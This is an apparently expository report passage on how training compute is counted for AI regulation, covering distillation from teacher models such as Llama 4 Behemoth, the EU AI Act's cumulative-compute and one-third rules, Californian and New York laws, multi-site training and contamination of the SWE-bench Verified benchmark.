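The excluded work grows faster than the final run when a developer shifts work out of that run, for example by spending more on synthetic data and experiments. If a developer's final runs fell from 22.6% of its research and development compute (MiniMax's share) to 9.6% (OpenAI's share), counting only final runs would understate the scaling step by a factor of about 2.4.

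Changing the counting rule between models has a similar effect. In the first example, the baseline's full total and the new model's final run are both 4 units. A developer that used the wide count for the baseline and the narrow count for the new model would report no increase, while one that did the reverse would report a 16-fold increase.

DeepSeek's reported costs for V3 and R1 are not directly comparable, because the $5.576 million for V3 includes pretraining and the $294,000 for R1 does not. Someone who compared them without reading the details would conclude that training costs had fallen by 95%. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* avoided this mistake by explaining that R1's cost came on top of about $6 million for the base model. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000 with Amodei's projection that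 building a new model could cost more than $100 billion.

DeepSeek isn't to blame for how others used its numbers. It listed the main exclusions right after V3's total cost, and it published enough about its test models for outsiders to estimate their compute. But others could easily repeat the cost without the exclusions, as *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, did when it gave the figure as $5.6 million. DeepSeek could have been clearer about the internal R1 model, which it described in the section on post-training but did not name among the exclusions.

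There is no evidence that DeepSeek chose what to count in order to make a scaling step look small. It would have gained little from doing so, because V3's low total then became the baseline for its next model.

The compute excluded from a count of final training runs can grow without any attempt to deceive, as it probably did at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so a count of final runs would show a decrease. But the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI avoided a larger run because it was under pressure to release a model quickly. Even if the figures for both final runs were accurate, an auditor would need the company's full compute records to measure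 how much work they left out.

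## Llama 4 and the compute hidden in a teacher model

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model, so the student's own compute count can leave out most of the compute behind it. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick and credited their quality to distillation from a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth. Behemoth's pretraining probably took about 13 times as much compute as Scout's and 23 times as much as Maverick's.

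### What Meta disclosed

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives the sizes of all three models, which are mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-V3. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a catalogue page based on Meta's documentation, gives token counts and GPU-hours for the two smaller ones. The compute estimates below use the rule of thumb for pretraining with active parameter counts.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | GPU-hours |
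|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | About 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.0 million |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | About 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.38 million |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Not published |

The estimate for Behemoth, 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is the least certain because Meta wrote that its overall training mixture had more than 30 trillion tokens, but not how many of them Behemoth processed. Meta also reported pretraining Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs, each performing 390 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the estimated compute would take about 48 days, or 37 million GPU-hours. The catalogue page's "cumulative" total of 7.38 million GPU-hours for pretraining covers only Scout and Maverick.

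Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, which scores Meta's openness about Llama 4, gave no credit for compute disclosure because Meta reported no FLOP figure for the final training runs or for development as a whole. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a news article about the release, says Meta did not disclose the details of the distillation.

Behemoth was still training when Meta released its student models, Scout and Maverick. *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had postponed the release to "fall or later" and that engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* relayed New York Times reporting that Meta finished training Behemoth but held it back because of disappointing internal results, and that testing stopped when the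 company launched its new Superintelligence Lab. The lab's first model, Muse Spark, followed in April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Meta never released Behemoth, so outsiders can't download it as they can Scout and Maverick.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "For breakfast she ate some eggs", and the student has to predict the last word. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only four words are possible.

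| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|
| toast | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| eggs | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| cereal | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| gravel | 0.01 | 0.20 |

Training then works as follows:

1. The developer runs the teacher on the words before "eggs" and records its probability for every possible next word. The teacher's parameters stay fixed.
2. The student makes its own prediction from the same words.
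3. The ordinary pretraining loss depends only on the student's probability for the word that really came next: −ln(0.20) = 1.61.
4. The distillation loss compares the student with the teacher on all four words. For each word, the developer multiplies the teacher's probability by ln(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability), then adds up the results. The total here is 0.19, and it would be zero if the student matched the teacher exactly.
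5. The developer combines the two losses and adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the result.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, write the combination as:

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × distillation loss

With α = 0.5, the loss in the example is 0.90. Meta varied the weighting during training, but did not publish its formula.

The text alone would push the student toward "eggs" and away from the other three words, even though "toast" would also make sense and "gravel" wouldn't. The student would need many similar sentences to learn how likely each word is, while the teacher supplies an estimate for all of them at once. The student does about the same arithmetic per token either way, so it learns more per FLOP of its own training. Researchers still disagree about the details of why this works. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025)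 lists several explanations, including the information in the teacher's ranking of wrong answers and reduced noise.

Running the teacher takes a lot of compute, though. Behemoth needs about 2 × 288 billion = 5.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce its probabilities for one token, while training Maverick on that token takes 6 × 17 billion = 1.0 × 10¹¹. Running Behemoth separately on all 22 trillion of Maverick's tokens would have taken about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly six times Maverick's own pretraining compute.

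Meta avoided most of this computation through what it called codistillation. Behemoth had to calculate its probabilities during its own pretraining, so Meta could use them to train Maverick on the same data. Meta ran Behemoth separately only for new data added to Maverick's training, and didn't disclose how much it added. Under a rule that counts only extra compute toward the student's total, most of the teacher's help would add nothing.

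### When distillation saves compute

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They divided the compute into three parts, which are approximately:

- **Student's training:** 6 × student parameters × student tokens
- **Teacher's outputs:** 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens
- **Teacher's training:** 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens

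When the total compute included the teacher's training and the teacher had only one student, ordinary pretraining always produced a better student than distillation for the same total. Distillation saved compute only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to a certain amount of compute, which was higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary pretraining did at least as well even when the teacher's training wasn't counted.

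A developer that wants one good small model therefore doesn't gain efficiency by training a teacher for it. But a limit that counts only the student's compute would give the developer a reason to train one, because the developer could use more compute in total while reporting less.

Running the teacher sometimes takes as much compute as distillation saves, or more. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared small student models trained on books, with and without a teacher. It counted the compute used to train the student and produce the teacher's outputs, but not to train the teacher. Distillation helped the students learn from less data, but with two of the three teachers it used compute less efficiently than ordinary training.

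A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Lu and Liu trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, using 24 different teachers. Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one with 1.7 billion parameters raised the student's average benchmark accuracy by 4.3%, while one with 8 billion, which took nearly five times as much compute to train, raised it by only 2.8%. Busbridge and colleagues also found that students eventually got worse as teachers improved, because the students could no longer imitate them well. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar limit on how strong a teacher can usefully be when the student learns from the teacher's feedback on text the student wrote.

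Lu and Liu's results also allow a rough estimate of how much extra training a teacher replaces. A teacher with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, lowered the student's perplexity (a measure based on pretraining loss) by 4.3% on text like its training data and 7.4% on other text. Their figures for ordinary training suggest that the student would have needed about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many tokens to improve that much without a teacher. Training the teacher took about 13 times as much compute as training the student. Ignoring the teacher would understate this student's effective compute by about a third, and adding all of the teacher's compute would overstate it roughly ninefold.

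Both distortions could be different at the scale of Llama 4. Meta reported "substantial quality improvements" from codistillation but reported no comparison with an undistilled Maverick.

### One step under four rules

Suppose a baseline model was trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and no teacher. The developer then trains a student with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 10²⁴ to generate the teacher's outputs. It had already used 5 × 10²⁵ to train the teacher. These numbers are close to those for Scout and Behemoth.

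| Rule | Compute counted for the student | Apparent step |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.3-fold |
| Add the teacher's outputs | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.7-fold |
| Also add a fifth of the teacher's training, because it has five students | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5-fold |
| Count everything | 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 18-fold |

According to Epoch AI, current policies typically count only the compute used to train the student model. Also counting the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs would change the total little for Llama 4, and codistillation could eliminate most of that extra compute.

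Dividing the teacher's compute among its students is reasonable when they are all real products, but a developer could train extra students to shrink each one's share. With eight students instead of five, the apparent step would fall from 5-fold to 3.75-fold, below a fourfold limit. The extra students could be tiny and take almost no compute to train.

Counting everything can also hide a step, even though it looks like the safest rule. Suppose the baseline had learned from the same teacher, and the developer now trains a student with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the baseline's own compute. If generating the teacher's outputs took 10²⁴ FLOP each time, the totals are 5.4 × 10²⁵ and 6.3 × 10²⁵. The step appears to be only 1.17-fold because the teacher's compute makes up most of both totals.

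For Meta's own models, whether compute went up or down depends on the counting rule. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Maverick used 0.06 times as much compute if only its own training is counted, and 1.5 times as much if Behemoth's training is added. Maverick scored about the same as the older model on MMLU (85.5% vs. 85.2%) and higher on MATH, a mathematics benchmark (61.2% vs. 53.5%). Distillation accounts for only part of the saving, since Maverick also benefited from its mixture-of-experts design and other improvements.

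### A teacher that nobody releases

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how a developer could deliberately exploit a rule that counts only the student's training compute. The developer trains an "Incognito" teacher above a legal compute threshold and never puts it on the market. It then distills the teacher into a student below the threshold and sells the student. The student may be about as capable as a model above the threshold, but it avoids the extra rules. Behemoth also ended up as an unreleased teacher with released students, but Meta had announced it publicly and apparently intended to release it.

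One of their remedies is to regulate a student model whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold, whatever the student's own compute. The other is to lower the threshold for models built through distillation and similar techniques, in proportion to the compute saved. They suggest lowering it by a factor of up to about ten, so a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could fall to about 10²⁵.

The evidence for a tenfold saving is mixed. Several of their examples compare a student with its teacher. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, the language model that taught it. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of its training compute. But a small model trained without a teacher might also have reached much of that performance. A fairer comparison is between distilled and undistilled models that perform equally well. In the data that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best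 distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. They acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure these savings.

Applied to a scaling step, the allowance would multiply the student's compute. For the student in the four-rule example, the choice of factor makes a large difference:

| Allowance | Adjusted compute | Apparent step |
|---|---|---|
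| None | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.3-fold |
| 1.5 times, as in Lu and Liu's experiment | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2-fold |
| 2.5 times | 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3-fold |
| 10 times | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 13-fold |

A fixed tenfold allowance would make it hard to understate the step, but it would also penalize developers whose students gained little from their teachers. Those developers might then avoid distillation or not report it.

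The main reply to the Incognito problem is that nobody needs to attribute the teacher's compute to the student if the rules cover every internal model. The teacher takes about 17 times as much compute as the baseline (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP versus 3 × 10²⁴), so a limit would apply before the teacher was finished. Evaluators would test the teacher, and the student would usually be weaker. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that the Incognito route depends heavily on whether regulators verify compute reports and check for models that companies use only internally.

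This reply is convincing for a single large teacher, provided someone measures that teacher. Public information won't be enough, because even Epoch AI's counts of models above various compute thresholds rely on publicly announced models. Maverick also came out while Behemoth was still training, so a rule that covered only finished models would have applied to Maverick, the student, before Behemoth, its teacher. And a teacher that only supplies probabilities doesn't need post-training, so evaluators who tested it without any could underestimate what a student could do after its own post-training.

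Measuring every model also wouldn't catch a developer whose teachers all stay below the limit. The developer could distill several of them into one student, or use each model to teach the next. Lu and Liu found that even a teacher with the same size and training budget as the student raised the student's benchmark accuracy by 1.5%. The gain is small, so this route would probably be slow, but counting only the student's compute would miss it.

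### A teacher that belongs to another company

A developer can also distill a competitor's model by paying for access to it and collecting its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with Claude on an "industrial scale". Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) reported this as an allegation. The number of exchanges alone doesn't show how much the three companies' models improved.

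Commercial access generally provides the text a model generates but not the probability it assigns to every possible token. A student model can train on that text like any other text. Epoch AI calls this training on synthetic data and reserves "distillation" for learning from the teacher's probabilities, so a reporting rule that named only one could miss the other.

Generating the answers would take little compute. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens and Claude used 100 billion parameters per token (both numbers are guesses), all 16 million exchanges would take about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. Even if one company had received every answer, adding this compute to the student's count would barely change it, however much the student learned from the answers.

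The student's developer can't count the teacher's compute because it doesn't know how much was used. Anthropic, for example, doesn't publish that figure for Claude. An honest developer could report which outside model it used and how many tokens it collected. A regulator could then add a standard allowance or ask the teacher's owner for the actual figure. A developer that had used fraudulent accounts would have little reason to report any of this.

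Measuring every internal model doesn't solve this problem either. The student's developer could have taken a large step from its own baseline even if the student is no more capable than a model that evaluators have already examined. Anthropic may have tested Claude thoroughly before selling access to it, but those tests can't show whether the student's developer has adequate safeguards for the new model.

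## The European Union's compute threshold and training divided into parts

Developers train most models in several stages and often keep training them after release. A developer that reports only one stage, or compares each update only with the previous one, can make a large scaling step look small. The European Union's AI Act deals with the first problem by counting a model's cumulative training compute.

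The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a class meant for models about as capable as the most advanced ones. These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Pretraining used about a third of that amount for DeepSeek-V3 and more than three times that amount for Llama 3.1 405B.

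A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission therefore asks developers to estimate a model's compute before the main pretraining run and to track it afterwards. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

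A developer above the threshold can still argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. The burden of proof is on the developer, but the Commission accepts benchmark results as evidence, so low scores would help the developer's case.

The threshold is a fixed level, not a limit on scaling steps. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a successor trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP fall into the same class, despite the tenfold increase in compute. But a regulator limiting steps would also have to decide which compute to count, and the Commission has already made many of those decisions.

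### What the Commission counts

The AI Act's introductory text explains that "cumulative" compute includes pretraining, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other methods meant to improve a model before deployment. Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

A group of outside experts recommended a somewhat different count. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed a rule that is inclusive by default: compute counts unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. For unclear cases, they suggested two questions:

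1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create training inputs that depend on the model's current state?

Compute counts if the answer to either question is yes. The second question covers reinforcement learning, for example, because the model learns from answers it generated itself. Despite the rule's name, the two questions exclude a lot of compute.

| Compute used for | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
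|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counted, including discarded examples | Not counted if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Not counted | Not counted if other models could reuse the data |
| Training a teacher model | Not counted | Usually not counted |
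| Training a reward model | Not counted | Usually not counted |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not counted |
| Existing models built into a larger one | All counted | Only the largest counted |

Under the Commission's rule on private synthetic data, a developer that generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues would have excluded the compute used to generate reusable data, partly to avoid treating companies that generate their own data differently from companies that acquire it elsewhere. They acknowledged that the Act lists synthetic data generation among the things to count.

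The exception for public data is easier to exploit. The Commission made it because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data. But a developer could remove the compute used to generate its own synthetic data from the count by publishing the data. Suppose pretraining takes 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating synthetic data takes another 25%, the same share as for Microsoft's phi-4. The total is 1.06 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. If the developer publishes the data, the total falls to 8.5 × 10²⁴, although the model is the same. Having to share the data with competitors may be enough to discourage this.

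The two approaches differ most when a developer combines existing models. Suppose it trains ten models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission would count 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nine times the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count 9 × 10²⁴, because they expected the combined model to draw mainly on abilities that the separate models already had. They conceded that developers could use their rule to hide compute, though they knew of no evidence that this would become common. The Commission's rule may overstate the combined model's abilities, but it is much harder to game.

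Leaving out teacher models lets a developer keep a large teacher in-house and release only its students. The teacher might still fall under the Act in its own right. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product or service for others. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt. The Commission's guidelines don't address whether training a student counts as essential work.

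Erben and colleagues warned that each definition of cumulative compute gives developers a reason to design training that meets the wording but defeats the purpose. Under the Commission's list of exceptions, for example, a developer could lower its total by using less compute on the final model and more on its teacher or reward models. The Commission noted that the list may change as technology develops, which leaves it room to respond.

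The Commission also lets developers use any method of estimation, provided that they judge the result to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. This margin is reasonable for estimates made before training, but it would be too loose for measuring scaling steps. Suppose compute rises fourfold, from 1 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer could report 1.43 × 10²⁵ for the baseline and 3.08 × 10²⁵ for the new model. Both true values are within 30% of the reported figures, but the apparent step is only 2.2-fold. A developer that chose those figures on purpose would be breaking the rule, which requires its best judgment. The Commission also expects developers to document their methods and assumptions, so an auditor could at least check whether they had estimated both models in the same way.

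### Whom the one-third rule covers

The Commission treats training after the main pretraining run differently depending on whether the original developer or someone else does it. If the original developer changes a model after that run, before or after release, it remains the same model, and the compute is added to its total. If OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o's pretraining, as their nearly identical losses suggest, the Commission would treat the two as one model, even though o3 is much more capable.

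The developer still has to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life. But this definition would work badly in a limit on scaling steps, because a developer could make a large advance through reinforcement learning and the result wouldn't count as a second model to compare with the first.

The one-third rule applies only to outside modifiers, meaning companies or people who change someone else's model and are not acting on the original developer's behalf. An outside modifier becomes legally responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, a fixed limit applies instead:

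| What the modifier knows | Modification must exceed |
|---|---|
| The original model's compute | One third of that compute |
| Only that the original has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Only that the original is an ordinary general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

A modifier that crosses the limit must document its changes and the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier also takes on the heavier duties.

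According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a law firm's commentary, earlier drafts also applied the one-third limit to changes by the original developer. That would have given regulators a number for deciding when an update was large enough to make a new model. Under the final guidelines, only a new large pretraining run creates a new model. The Commission describes this as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities, but doesn't give a minimum size. A developer could therefore add a lot of pretraining to an old model and describe it as further development of the same model.

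For now, developers have a practical reason to divide training into parts. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 don't have to comply with the EU's rules until August 2, 2027, and this grace period covers a model's whole lifecycle. Clifford Chance points out that a developer could therefore argue that an old model keeps its grace period even after the developer modifies it.

### What the one-third rule misses

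DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows how much an outside modifier could achieve without reaching the limit. Suppose an outside company, instead of DeepSeek, had done the reinforcement learning that turned V3's pretrained model into R1-Zero and raised its AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 77.9%. The limit would have been a third of V3's pretraining compute, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The reinforcement learning took an estimated 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 180 times less. That is also below the lowest fixed limit, 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, so the company would not have become responsible for the new model.

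This conclusion doesn't depend on the estimate being exact. Erben and colleagues, relying on an early outside estimate, put R1's post-training at about 20% of its total compute, or a quarter of its pretraining compute. Their figure was far too high, but it is still below a third.

The Commission chose one third because it expected a modification of that size to change a model significantly. R1-Zero suggests that a much smaller one can too, at least in mathematics. The main argument for a high limit is that it spares small developers the legal duties. According to the Commission's FAQ, most fine-tuning will stay below the one-third limit. A limit low enough to cover R1-Zero would also cover many changes that barely affect what a model can do.

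Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a limit of 15% for a different purpose. They were responding to an executive order on AI that President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump has since revoked. The order had a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations but left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have pretrained a model to just below the threshold and then used fine-tuning to take it further. They recommended counting fine-tuning if it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, in one round or in total. They derived the figure from *Chinchilla*, a 2022 paper on how loss changes with compute:

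1. The standard deviation of the loss in the paper's data is about 1%.
2. A fall of about 2% is therefore enough to show, with roughly 95% confidence, that a model has improved.
3. Loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Lowering it by 2% requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times as much compute, an increase of 14.4%.
4. Rounding up to 15% reduces the risk of false alarms.

This calculation shows how much extra pretraining produces a detectable improvement in loss. It is of little use for judging reinforcement learning, and the 15% rule would have left R1-Zero's training out of the count. Pistillo and Villalobos noted exceptions, including a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. They still preferred to leave out small amounts because fine-tuning is so common. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000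 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

The Commission asks original developers to count every FLOP, which closes the gap in the rules. But adding R1-Zero's reinforcement learning to V3's pretraining raises the total by only 0.2%, so the step still looks tiny. To notice this kind of advance, a regulator would need to test the model or measure its effective compute with post-training included.

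### Growing a model from a smaller one

A developer can also build on earlier training through model expansion, which means adding new parameters to a trained model and then training the larger model. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collected estimates that expansion saves between 20% and 76% of the compute that training from scratch would need to reach the same performance.

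The highest estimate comes from an image model. On language models, the same method saved 59.9% for a small GPT and 39.2% for BERT. Another method saved 44.7% for BERT and 22.5% for a version of GPT-2. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the savings could be quite different for a frontier model.

| Compute saved | Equivalent compute without expansion |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times the amount used |
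| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 76% | 4.2 times |

At the top of the range, a developer could take a fourfold step in effective compute without increasing raw compute. At 60%, a reported twofold step would equal a fivefold one.

To allow for these savings, Pistillo and Villalobos suggested lowering the EU threshold for expanded models from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or to 2 × 10²⁴ for extra caution. The Commission instead requires developers to count the compute used to train any existing parameters they build into a new model. This prevents them from hiding the smaller model's training, but it doesn't adjust for the compute saved. That is reasonable for a count of raw compute, since the developer did use less. Lowering the threshold only for expanded models would single out one efficient method among many.

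### California and New York

California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU adopt the same figure because they thought 10²⁵ would cover too many older models.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a gap for training in stages. As Pistillo and Villalobos read it, the bill applied to fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10²⁶ operations. A developer could have pretrained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.4 × 10²⁶, without falling under the bill.

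California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, closes this gap. Its compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer makes to an earlier model. The law also applies once a developer starts training a model above the threshold, so a developer can't avoid it by keeping the model in-house. But SB 53 has no specific rule on synthetic data or teacher models. A developer that shifted compute from training to data generation could argue for a lower total in California than in Europe.

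New York's legislature treated distillation differently in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. The bill covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. Above that cost, a developer could not have escaped the bill by releasing a small model distilled from a very large one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it largely into line with California's law.

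### Many small updates

A cumulative count prevents a developer from treating each stage of training as if the earlier ones had never happened. For a limit on scaling steps, it also matters which earlier model serves as the baseline. Suppose a developer must test its model after every fourfold rise in compute, and it makes four updates that each double the total:

| Update | Total compute (start = 1) | Compared with the previous update | Compared with the last tested model |
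|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2-fold: no test | 2-fold: no test |
| Second | 4 | 2-fold: no test | 4-fold: test |
| Third | 8 | 2-fold: no test | 2-fold: no test |
| Fourth | 16 | 2-fold: no test | 4-fold: test |

If the developer compares each update with the previous one, compute rises sixteenfold and the rule never requires a test. If it compares each update with the last model it tested, the rule requires two tests. The FLOP counts are accurate in both cases, so an auditor who checked only those would find nothing wrong.

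Using the last tested model as the baseline works only if the test was thorough. Otherwise, the developer could run a quick test after each doubling and reset the baseline. The developer would never reach the fourfold threshold, and nobody would test a model thoroughly. A rule could prevent this by specifying which tests reset the baseline, or by letting only an outside evaluator reset it.

The same problem could arise under the one-third rule. Suppose an outside company modifies a model three times, each time using 30% of the compute behind the latest version. Total compute rises to 1.3, then 1.69, then 2.2 times the original. Each modification uses less than one third of the compute behind the version it started from, but together they use more than the original training did. If the company had to add up its modifications and compare them with the original model, it would cross the limit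 on the second one. The guidelines don't specify whether modifiers have to do this. Pistillo and Villalobos avoided the problem in their 15% proposal by counting fine-tuning in the aggregate.

Companies release small updates to fix problems and give customers improvements sooner, so these updates aren't necessarily an attempt to avoid a rule. Erben and colleagues also expected some developers to move toward continuous training, in which compute builds up gradually without clear start and end points. A developer that trained this way would have no obvious series of models to compare, and "the previous model" might be only a few hours old. A rule for such a developer would need to use total compute since the last full test.

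### Training spread across several sites

Training in several data centers doesn't change the legal total. If a developer uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at each of three sites to train one model, it has used 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has to notify the Commission. The Commission would have difficulty finding out about the training if the developer didn't report it.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already collect much of the relevant information for billing and for monitoring performance. Erben and colleagues describe several signals that could help a regulator:

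- **Hardware:** A customer with tens of thousands of AI chips joined by a fast network probably isn't using them for ordinary business software.
- **Time:** The number of chips, their top speed and the length of the rental give an estimate of how much compute the customer had available.
- **Activity:** Data traffic within and between chips gives a better estimate of how much computation they performed, and can help distinguish training from other work.

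The first two signals require little more than billing records. Even the third gives only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because a customer may also use its chips to run finished models or do research.

If the three sites in the example belonged to different cloud companies, each company would see only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the threshold, and could not tell that the total exceeded it. A regulator could tell only if all three companies shared their data and it could match the accounts to the same customer. For this reason, Erben and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks must under money-laundering rules. They think a sufficiently motivated developer might still be able to evade oversight by splitting its training among several providers.

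Legal and political obstacles may be harder to overcome than technical ones. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators the authority to demand data from cloud companies. About three quarters of data centers are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments, especially the United States. Cloud companies may also resist sharing confidential information about their customers. Their records are a weaker check on developers that own their data centers or belong to the same company as their cloud provider, as Google DeepMind does.

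The EU still depends heavily on what developers declare. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers raised this problem in an open letter to EU leaders in November. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims itself, including claims about how much compute they use.

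## SWE-bench Verified and test answers in the training data

Outsiders usually depend on the developer for compute figures, but anyone with access to a model can run it on a public benchmark. However, the benchmark's answers are often public too and can end up in the model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented recent case of this.

The benchmark tests whether models can repair real software. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. Each problem works as follows:

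1. A user reported a fault on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and a programmer later fixed it.
2. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix.
3. The model changes the code without seeing the tests that will judge it.
4. The evaluator runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. The other checks that the rest of the software still works. The model has to pass both.

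Developers train models on large amounts of public code, including popular projects like these. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) found more than 85% of the source projects for six bug-fixing benchmarks in The Stack v2, the largest public dataset of code for training. Such datasets usually contain a recent copy of each project, which often includes the fix. A model can therefore learn the answer even if its developer never trains it on the benchmark itself.

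### Why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts filter an older set of problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests.

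OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Most of the faulty tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. Other tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose these problems for o3's poor results on them. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of all 500.

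Tests can also be too lenient, which raises scores, while tests that are too strict lower them. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) investigates repairs that pass the benchmark's tests but are wrong.

OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One test required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced that parameter.

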